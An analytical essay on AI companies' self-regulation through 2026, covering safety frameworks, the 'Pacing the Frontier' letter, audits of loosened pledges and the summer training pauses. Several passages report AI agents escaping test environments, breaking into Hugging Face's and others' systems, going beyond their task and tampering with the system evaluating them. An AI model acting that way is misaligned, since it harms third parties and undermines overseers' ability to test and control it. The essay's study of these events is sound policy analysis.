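| Threshold | A significant increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs that a model can act on its own | "High" or "critical" risk in any of four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy |
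| When to test | After every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and at least every three months | After every doubling of effective computing power |
| Safeguards | Security against thieves other than states; a model that resists expert attempts to misuse it | Measures that bring the risk down to "medium" before release |
| If safeguards fall short | Pause training or delay release | No release at "high"; no further development at "critical" |

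Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a company whose model did well enough on the biological test to suggest that it was near the threshold would have had to secure the weights and block dangerous answers before releasing the model. If its security team needed another four months, the company would have had to wait, even if a competitor was about to release something similar. How long the limit would delay a release therefore depended on how quickly the company could finish the safeguards, and nobody knew that when the policy was written.

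Anthropic modelled its "AI Safety Levels" loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. In doing so, it adopted a useful idea from recombinant DNA research, that precautions should get stricter as the hazard grows. But while biologists already knew how to run a laboratory at the highest level of containment, Anthropic left its fourth level undefined in its first policy and promised to define it before training a model at the third.

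The NIH could enforce its guidelines by withdrawing a university's grants, whereas in 2023 each AI company wrote its own test, ran it and judged the result. Testing is also weaker than containment in one way, because a test can establish that a model has a dangerous ability, but a poor score might only mean that the testers failed to bring the ability out.

Public alarm probably affected the timing of these frameworks more than their content. They came after the pause letter, and in the autumn the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before an international summit in November. The timing fits an attempt to pre-empt regulation, since a company that already has a policy can offer it as a model for any law. But the frameworks' central ideas came from people who had spent years working on catastrophic risk and wanted stricter rules than most politicians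 were then considering.

### *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026

The next big appeal came from inside the companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It argues that AI companies believe they could soon automate their own research, that progress might then become too fast for anyone to control the results, and that slowing down alone would put any company or country at too great a disadvantage. This last point is the free-rider problem from the theory of self-regulation.

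More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the letter within days. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of Anthropic's co-founders. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, while Meta declined to comment. Two non-profit groups helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

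The letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet, despite Gold's headline. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this is why so many people signed, because someone unsure whether a slowdown is necessary can still want the means to carry one out. The signers disagree about much else. The Decoder quotes a Google employee who thinks deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but who preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. An OpenAI researcher hoped the new tools would not become excessive. The 2026 letter does not name any experiments to defer, although the scientists of 1974 had done so.

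The text relies on a forecast by insiders. It mentions neither an accident nor public fear, although it appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their confined environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's first explanation was that the models were looking for answers to the test. Organisers usually need more than a week to collect a thousand signatures, so they may have settled the wording before the disclosure.

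The signers' personal comments are less restrained. Dawn Song of Meta cites tests in which AI agents found and exploited flaws in real software. An OpenAI engineer compares self-improving AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction", and a signer at Anthropic mentions splitting the atom. Molecular biologists made the same comparison in the 1970s. The comments prominently displayed on the site do not refer to films.

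Both AI meetings at Asilomar had discussed the letter's subject, machines that speed up their own development. In 2009 experts doubted that such machines would ever exist. In 2017 they agreed that these systems would need strict controls but did not specify any. By 2026 many of the people building AI thought such systems were close and said that the controls did not exist.

### Amodei's essays and the reaction

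In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his two reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had gone well beyond their task. He warned that within six to twelve months more capable agents could take over large networks of computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He did not cite public fear as a reason.

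He proposed three steps:

1. Each company admits outside evaluators, with access like that of employees, who check whether it follows its own safety rules and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise make this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, China above all.

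Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also thought research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That limit would be much weaker than the one Amodei wanted, because an unreleased model can still help to build the next one or escape from a test.

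King and Lenox wanted informed outsiders with the power to punish. According to press accounts of the plan, Amodei's evaluators could verify and report but not stop a training run.

Public alarm seems to have affected the reception of Amodei's essay more than its argument. In the newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto says that Amodei's timing was excellent because worry about AI had gone mainstream after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. Alberto also reports the suspicion that the essay was marketing. Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft of the document it would need to sell shares to the public, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

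The commercial motive is hard to judge. A reputation for caution could help sell shares, and an agreed slowdown would benefit whichever company is already ahead. But investors also pay for growth, and a company that actually slowed down would have less to offer them. The commitment Amodei made alone, to admit evaluators, requires fairly little of Anthropic. His more demanding proposals depend on others, so they don't yet show what Anthropic would give up.

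Governments were unenthusiastic. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. In 1974, by contrast, the government agency that scientists approached agreed to help them.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned to legislation and to what Anthropic was doing voluntarily in the meantime. Mowshowitz's December commentary, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Amodei sets out five elements as a minimum for any effective law and opposes a broad federal override of state laws. Within three months, his emphasis had moved from agreements among companies towards statutes.

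The sequel also describes how a norm might spread without a law. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This resembles the cascade in Finnemore and Sikkink's theory, with scarce engineers in place of respectable states. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. His bigger objection is that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to move faster by competing to be the most responsible company at the frontier.

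### Is AI like recombinant DNA?

In 2015 Grace listed conditions that seemed to have helped the biologists at Asilomar. Six of those conditions are useful for comparison with AI in 2026.

| | Recombinant DNA, mid-1970s | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the field | Small | Thousands of researchers, but few companies at the frontier |
| Dominant funder | The NIH | None |
| Commercial stakes | Low at first | Very high |
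| Concreteness of the hazard | Specific experiments, no known victims | Actual break-ins, plus less definite fears of losing control |
| Legal liability | A warning from lawyers about possible claims | Identifiable victims |
| Feedback from safe experiments | Plentiful within a few years | Limited, because each new model may behave differently |

Several of Grace's statements about AI are now out of date. She wrote that AI researchers rarely led efforts to reduce the risk, but in 2026 the chief scientists of leading companies signed a joint appeal. She described people preparing for dangers at least fifteen years away, while Amodei was writing about the next six to twelve months. Her examples of what people feared, such as total unemployment or government by non-humans, were far less concrete than a break-in at a named company. On these points, AI is now more like recombinant DNA than when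 she compared them.

Thousands of people now work on AI, but only the handful of companies that can train the most capable models would have to agree on limits. The size of the field is therefore less of an obstacle than it looks, although the astronomer Martin Rees suggested, in remarks that Grace reports, that consensus was easier in the 1970s because there were fewer scientists and less competition. Unlike biologists who agree to postpone experiments, competitors who agree to hold back a product may break competition law, which is one reason Amodei wants governments involved.

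The lack of a dominant funder matters more. Scientists kept the 1974 moratorium even though there was no penalty for breaking it, so a short pause may not need one, but the NIH's money was probably essential to the guidelines that followed. AI companies depend on investment and sales. Their investors could in principle insist on safety, but they also stand to gain from speed.

If Grace is right, companies in biology followed the guidelines more rigorously than most universities, so commercial interests did not weaken compliance there. She thinks the companies had good reason to comply and more money to spend on safety. But containment only made experiments more expensive, whereas pacing would delay an AI company's product, which is a far greater sacrifice. Berg told her that publicly funded scientists should find common cause with the public before commercial interests become involved, but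 in AI that opportunity has largely passed.

Liability might restrain AI developers more than it restrained the scientists at Asilomar. The lawyers there described hypothetical injuries, but by 2026 one company had broken into another's systems through its own models, and the victim could say when it happened and what it cost. A developer that expects to pay for such damage has a reason to prevent it, whether or not the press covers it.

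The comparison fails most seriously on feedback. The biologists' bacterium was much the same from year to year, so reassuring results accumulated. An AI company that releases a harmless model learns something about that model but less about the next one, which it has deliberately made more capable. The tests may also mislead. Outlook India notes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to interfere with the system evaluating them.

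The staged release of GPT-2 is the closest AI has come to the biologists' experience, because researchers could learn something from each version about the slightly larger one after it. The method depends on small steps and enough time between them to notice harm. A slower pace would provide both, which may be a better argument for it than any analogy with an epidemic.

### Who should write the rules?

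Green sees the important resemblance between AI and Asilomar as political. He argues that technology companies keep control, as he thinks the biologists did, by turning moral questions into checklists and software tools that only engineers can apply. People then debate how to build a system well and no longer discuss whether to build it. He calls the 2017 meeting at Asilomar "an ironic parallel".

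His evidence includes an ethnography of Silicon Valley whose authors routinely heard people at ethics events describe ethics as a way to stave off government regulation. Most accusations of pre-emption lack such direct evidence of motive. He also discusses Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team, after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. The case complicates his argument somewhat, because Gebru and Mitchell were technical experts too, and their expertise gave them no authority when it threatened the business. The arrangement therefore seems to protect the company more than the profession.

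Frontier safety frameworks fit his description in part. Specialists have to define a threshold for biological weapons and test for it, and in 2023 those specialists worked for the company or at its invitation. The frameworks concentrated on catastrophic risks that a test might detect. They mostly left out lost jobs and surveillance, which many members of the public care about more but which are harder to turn into a threshold.

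Limits written without specialist knowledge tend not to work. Thousands of people signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4", but a company could not have told from the letter whether its next model was covered. The state laws on geoengineering failed in a similar way, because they did not cover the aircraft trails that their supporters feared. To write a workable limit on AI, somebody has to know which abilities are dangerous and what evidence would reveal them.

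Baltimore and Berg, two of the organisers of Asilomar, limit this reply themselves. They told Grace that a conference like theirs suits scientific questions but is a poor way to settle others, such as the dispute over stem cells, where a similar attempt failed. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is a scientific question, but AI also raises questions that aren't, such as how much risk a faster cure for cancer justifies and how many years society should have to adjust to automated research. *Pacing the Frontier* is partly about these non-scientific questions, and its signers took them to a government instead of settling them among themselves, which fits poorly with Green's account.

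Specialists can also misjudge the danger. The 2009 panel was highly expert, and it recommended telling the public not to worry about losing control of AI. Five years later, many researchers were less sure. A workable arrangement would have people who understand the models design the tests, and a body that answers to the public decide how much risk is acceptable. Cambridge gave the public a similar role in 1976, when it asked a board of citizens whether recombinant DNA research should go ahead.

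## Document audits: whether AI companies' limits have held

AI companies wrote most of their own limits. Outsiders rarely see what happens inside the laboratories, so most evidence on whether those limits have held comes from documents the companies publish. Researchers have audited these documents by looking for proof that companies kept their promises, grading how firm the promises are, and tracking how the wording changes.

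### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including promises to test their models for dangerous abilities and protect model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own publications through the end of 2024 for evidence on each. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

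OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The average was 53%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and 11 of the 16 companies got no points for protecting their model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score for weight protection as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is consistent with their report that 11 companies scored zero and none got all three available points.

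A low score doesn't prove that a company broke a promise. The companies had agreed to report publicly on only one of the eight subjects, and a company with good security may prefer not to describe it. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, but half of the 16 made no models that produce either.

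The audit also has no baseline, so it can't show whether companies behaved differently because they had promised to. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged about 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already suited the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect how easy the commitments were for each company to keep.

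### How firm the promises are

Twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Each framework received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A company that wrote "we will" scored higher than one that wrote "we may consider".

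Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues accept that their standard is aspirational for such a young industry. But a company that adopted the best existing provision for every criterion would score 54%, so the difficulty of the standard only partly explains the low scores.

Companies scored lowest on the provisions an outsider would need to tell whether a company had broken its commitments. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and seven had nothing on internal audits of AI risk. Most used discretionary wording even for decisions as important as pausing development. If a company says only that it may consider a pause, nobody can show that it has broken its promise.

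Stelling and colleagues graded the text of each framework, so a company could score well with a good framework that it ignored, or badly with a vague one despite careful habits. They checked whether a framework described a process but did not judge the quality of that process. They disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third.

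The audits record one apparent lapse in practice. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing a report on the model's test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. Grok 4 exceeded the thresholds for cyberattack skills in xAI's draft framework, and the final framework, published in August, omitted those thresholds. The timing looks bad for xAI, though a draft framework is less binding than a final one.

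### How the wording changes

Stelling and colleagues noticed that xAI and Google DeepMind had loosened some commitments without a clear explanation. To measure how often companies do this, Zhu collected every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks. He compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions from the seven companies that had revised their frameworks, tracing 710 commitments. He counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, force or consequences, who was responsible for it, or what the company would disclose. He then checked whether someone reading the company's own account of the revision would learn of the change.

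A sentence from Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, shows how the coding works.

1. Zhu identifies the commitment. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models or delay releasing them whenever its safety procedures fell behind. He files this under the consequences of a test result.
2. He finds the matching passage in the next version, from October 2024. If a model needed stronger safeguards that the company couldn't provide immediately, Anthropic would now "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Two senior officers could approve temporary measures.
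3. He decides whether the change is material and which way it goes. The consequence has changed from stopping to managing the risk in the meantime, so he codes it as a weakening.
4. He checks Anthropic's account. Its changelog described eleven changes and did not mention this one, so he codes the weakening as silent.

In its changelog for that revision, reprinted in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. That description has some merit, because the temporary measures had to give the same level of assurance as the full ones, and Anthropic still promised elsewhere to pause training if a new model became as capable as one whose required security was not yet in place. But Anthropic had narrowed its pause pledge about sixteen months before it publicly dropped it.

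Companies published some account of the revisions that contained 392 of the material changes. They did not mention 30% of these changes, and for another 34% they named the general subject without saying what had changed or in which direction. Anthropic usually publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit, but did not do so for its largest revision, the February 2026 rewrite. It explained that rewrite in more than 14,000 words but did not mention 27 of the 86 material changes.

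Companies loosened, removed or relocated commitments in 75% of their changes to existing ones. They also added 173 new commitments. If those additions count as changes, slightly less than half of all changes weakened a commitment. Companies fully announced 48% of the changes that strengthened a commitment but only 30% of those that weakened one. They left nearly equal shares of the two unmentioned, so they seem to describe weakening changes more vaguely rather than hide them more often.

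The main weakness of Zhu's audit is that no other person coded the changes independently. He used Claude, Anthropic's own model, for much of the first coding, and other runs and versions of Claude for the checks. Re-examining the disputed cases cut the share of wholly unmentioned changes from 53% to 30%, so that figure depends heavily on how those cases are coded. The share that companies failed to announce fully changed little, from 67% to 64%.

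### Three pledges that companies loosened

The table compares the wording of three prominent pledges before and after a company changed them.

| | Earlier pledge | Later wording | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2025 | No weapons or other technology whose main purpose is to injure people | Human oversight, and respect for international law and human rights | Democracies should lead in a global competition over AI |
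| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release unless safeguards bring the risk down to "medium" | Safeguards may change if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones | The rival's release would already have raised the risk |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause training if the required security is not in place | Delay only under conditions that depend on competitors | If one company stops, the least careful ones set the pace |

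Google had made its weapons pledge in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two senior executives, announced the new principles in a blog post that did not point out the deletion. Human Rights Watch objected that a leading company was abandoning limits it had set for itself. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed from its ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that the company would now probably work on technology that could kill people. Google's argument about democracies is a reason to help their armed forces, but not a reason to replace a ban with a promise of human oversight.

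OpenAI was more open about its change, which it listed in its changelog. Before lowering its safeguards, it would have to confirm that the rival had released such a system, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival. Stelling and colleagues object that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry's standards slip. OpenAI's conditions only partly address this, because a company can stay slightly more protective than its least careful rival while that rival weakens its safeguards. Google DeepMind added a similar provision to its framework later in 2025. The April 2025 text was still OpenAI's latest version in Zhu's collection in September 2026, although Axios had reported in August that the company planned to rewrite its safety rules.

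Anthropic's case is more complicated because people disagree about what it had promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments, but he conceded that it had been easy to get a different impression. A reader commenting on his post on LessWrong quoted an earlier description of such policies and argued that it would be odd to read "we will delay" as "unless others don't".

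The escape clause had also broadened. Williams and Freund point out that in 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it covered any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. By 2026 an executive was asking why the company should make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", in a remark to TIME quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

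Williams and Freund accept that the competitive problem is real, but they still see drawbacks to dropping the pledge. They argue that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the danger serious, and that a report in which the company admits high risk but justifies a release will not get the same reaction. Other companies may also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. Williams and Freund suggest promises that Anthropic could have made regardless of what its rivals did, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys its most capable models.

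Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since 8 July 2026, keeps the new approach. Anthropic promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor with a comparable model can show strong safeguards and Anthropic can't yet match them. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all the company's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. Under the July revision, a model doesn't meet the doubling test if AI tools only make up for a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic also writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but this doesn't oblige it to pause.

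None of the three companies claimed that the hazard had shrunk, so all three changes count as decay. Each pointed to competitors instead, as the free-rider model predicts. Anthropic has the best excuse, because it kept the safeguards it already had and explained itself at length. Google has the weakest, because its pledge didn't depend on a difficult forecast and the company could have kept it by declining certain contracts.

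### The pauses of 2026

Six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work. During the summer, AI agents at both companies had broken into other organisations' computer systems.

| | What stopped | What prompted it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 7 August | Internal work on the model GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stronger controls | OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyberattack abilities | Release to selected customers began on 3 September |
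| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Training to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run | A break-in by its agents in July | The first pause lasted two weeks, and the large run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | External tests of cyberattack skills, and riskier training environments | Break-ins during tests of its models | The training pause lasted several weeks |
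| OpenAI, by 25 September | All other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | A new incident on 20 September | No restart announced by early October |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably keep within its authority in internal tests | OpenAI shelved the release |

The dates of OpenAI's August pauses come mostly from its own *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and the dates of Anthropic's from its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). News agencies disagree about what prompted OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to the incident of 20 September, while the Associated Press connected it with earlier episodes in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. The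 evidence for the shelved release is a *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters relayed.

These pauses are the best evidence so far that AI companies will give up something valuable for safety. The earlier pledges also made a difference. In its February post, Anthropic says its policy led it to build filters that block dangerous answers about chemical and biological weapons, and it introduced the stricter safeguards in May 2025. But it did not stop training to do so, and neither company is known to have halted training under its framework before the summer of 2026.

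An incident may restrain a company better than a threshold does because there is less to argue about. Anthropic complained in February that its models had come close to thresholds without clearly crossing them. Its quick tests of biological risk were inconclusive, and slower laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had appeared. A break-in has a date and a victim and attracts investigators, so the company doesn't have to decide whether it happened.

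The importance of the August pauses is easy to overstate. They were short and covered only part of each company's work. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest training run, and Anthropic released new models on 1 and 22 September. Some of the stoppages may also have been ordinary maintenance, since a company whose test environments leak has to repair them before it can safely continue. The companies themselves decided when it was safe to resume. OpenAI's next serious incident came about three weeks after its largest run restarted, which suggests its first repairs were not enough.

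It is also hard to separate the effect of incidents from that of pledges. OpenAI's decision of 7 August followed from the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks in its framework, though the July break-in had probably made the company more cautious about it. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level and limited the full cyberattack abilities to a small group of testers. This is how a framework is supposed to work, but I would read the sequence differently if OpenAI had imposed the same controls before anything had gone wrong.

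### Does the record show capture?

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he thought were harming start-ups. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fear of the systems the company was building.

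Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic preferred a national standard and had supported California's law, SB 53, because there wasn't one. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main duties. He also saw no reason why Anthropic would want to hurt start-ups, since many of its customers are start-ups.

Capture requires more than supporting a law: the rules must also repeatedly work against their stated purpose. Sacks can show that Anthropic wanted such laws, since the company writes that encouraging them was "exactly what our RSP had set out to do", but he did not show that the result went against the public interest. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on Anthropic and its largest rivals. The break-ins of 2026 also make the fear harder to dismiss as invented, although a company can profit from a justified fear.

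The laws may require too little, which is a better argument for capture than Sacks's and nearly the opposite of it. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Since the company writes the framework, it can reduce its legal risk by promising less. The European code requires a changelog, but Zhu argues that a company could satisfy this requirement with a general description that hides individual changes.

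A legal minimum can lead a company to weaken a voluntary promise. In one small example, Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, the interval in the European code, and said it was aligning its schedule "with regulatory obligations".

Zhu's figures satisfy part of the test, because most changes to existing commitments favoured the companies, which made those changes themselves. But some loosening may serve a framework's purpose. When Anthropic moved from testing every three months to every six, for example, it said the shorter interval had forced its staff to test often instead of thoroughly. The laws don't seem to have sped up the loosening. Weakenings made up 78% of changes to existing commitments in revisions completed before California's law took effect in January 2026, and 72% in those completed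 afterwards.

We lack evidence that companies persuaded legislators to leave the content of the frameworks to them. The closest example is an earlier California bill, SB 1047. In 2024 Anthropic asked its author to remove the state's power to penalise developers before any harm had occurred, and he narrowed the bill partly in response. The governor vetoed it anyway, and SB 53 followed a year later with lighter duties. In this case a company helped weaken a proposed rule, but other companies opposed the bill outright, and a single case can't establish a pattern. Comparing successive drafts of SB 53 with the companies' letters about it would be a better test.

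On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be specific, fit the companies that sign them and allow the public to check compliance. An outside auditor could help with this, depending on who chooses the auditor and whether anyone else sees the findings.

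The accord isn't regulatory capture just because the companies took part in it, and a wish to head off regulation doesn't obviously explain it either. Trump had already rejected new guardrails for AI, so there was little federal regulation to head off, and OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules earlier the same month. State laws are a more plausible target. If the signatories start citing the accord as a reason to override those laws, while the auditors' findings stay private, the case for capture will be much stronger.
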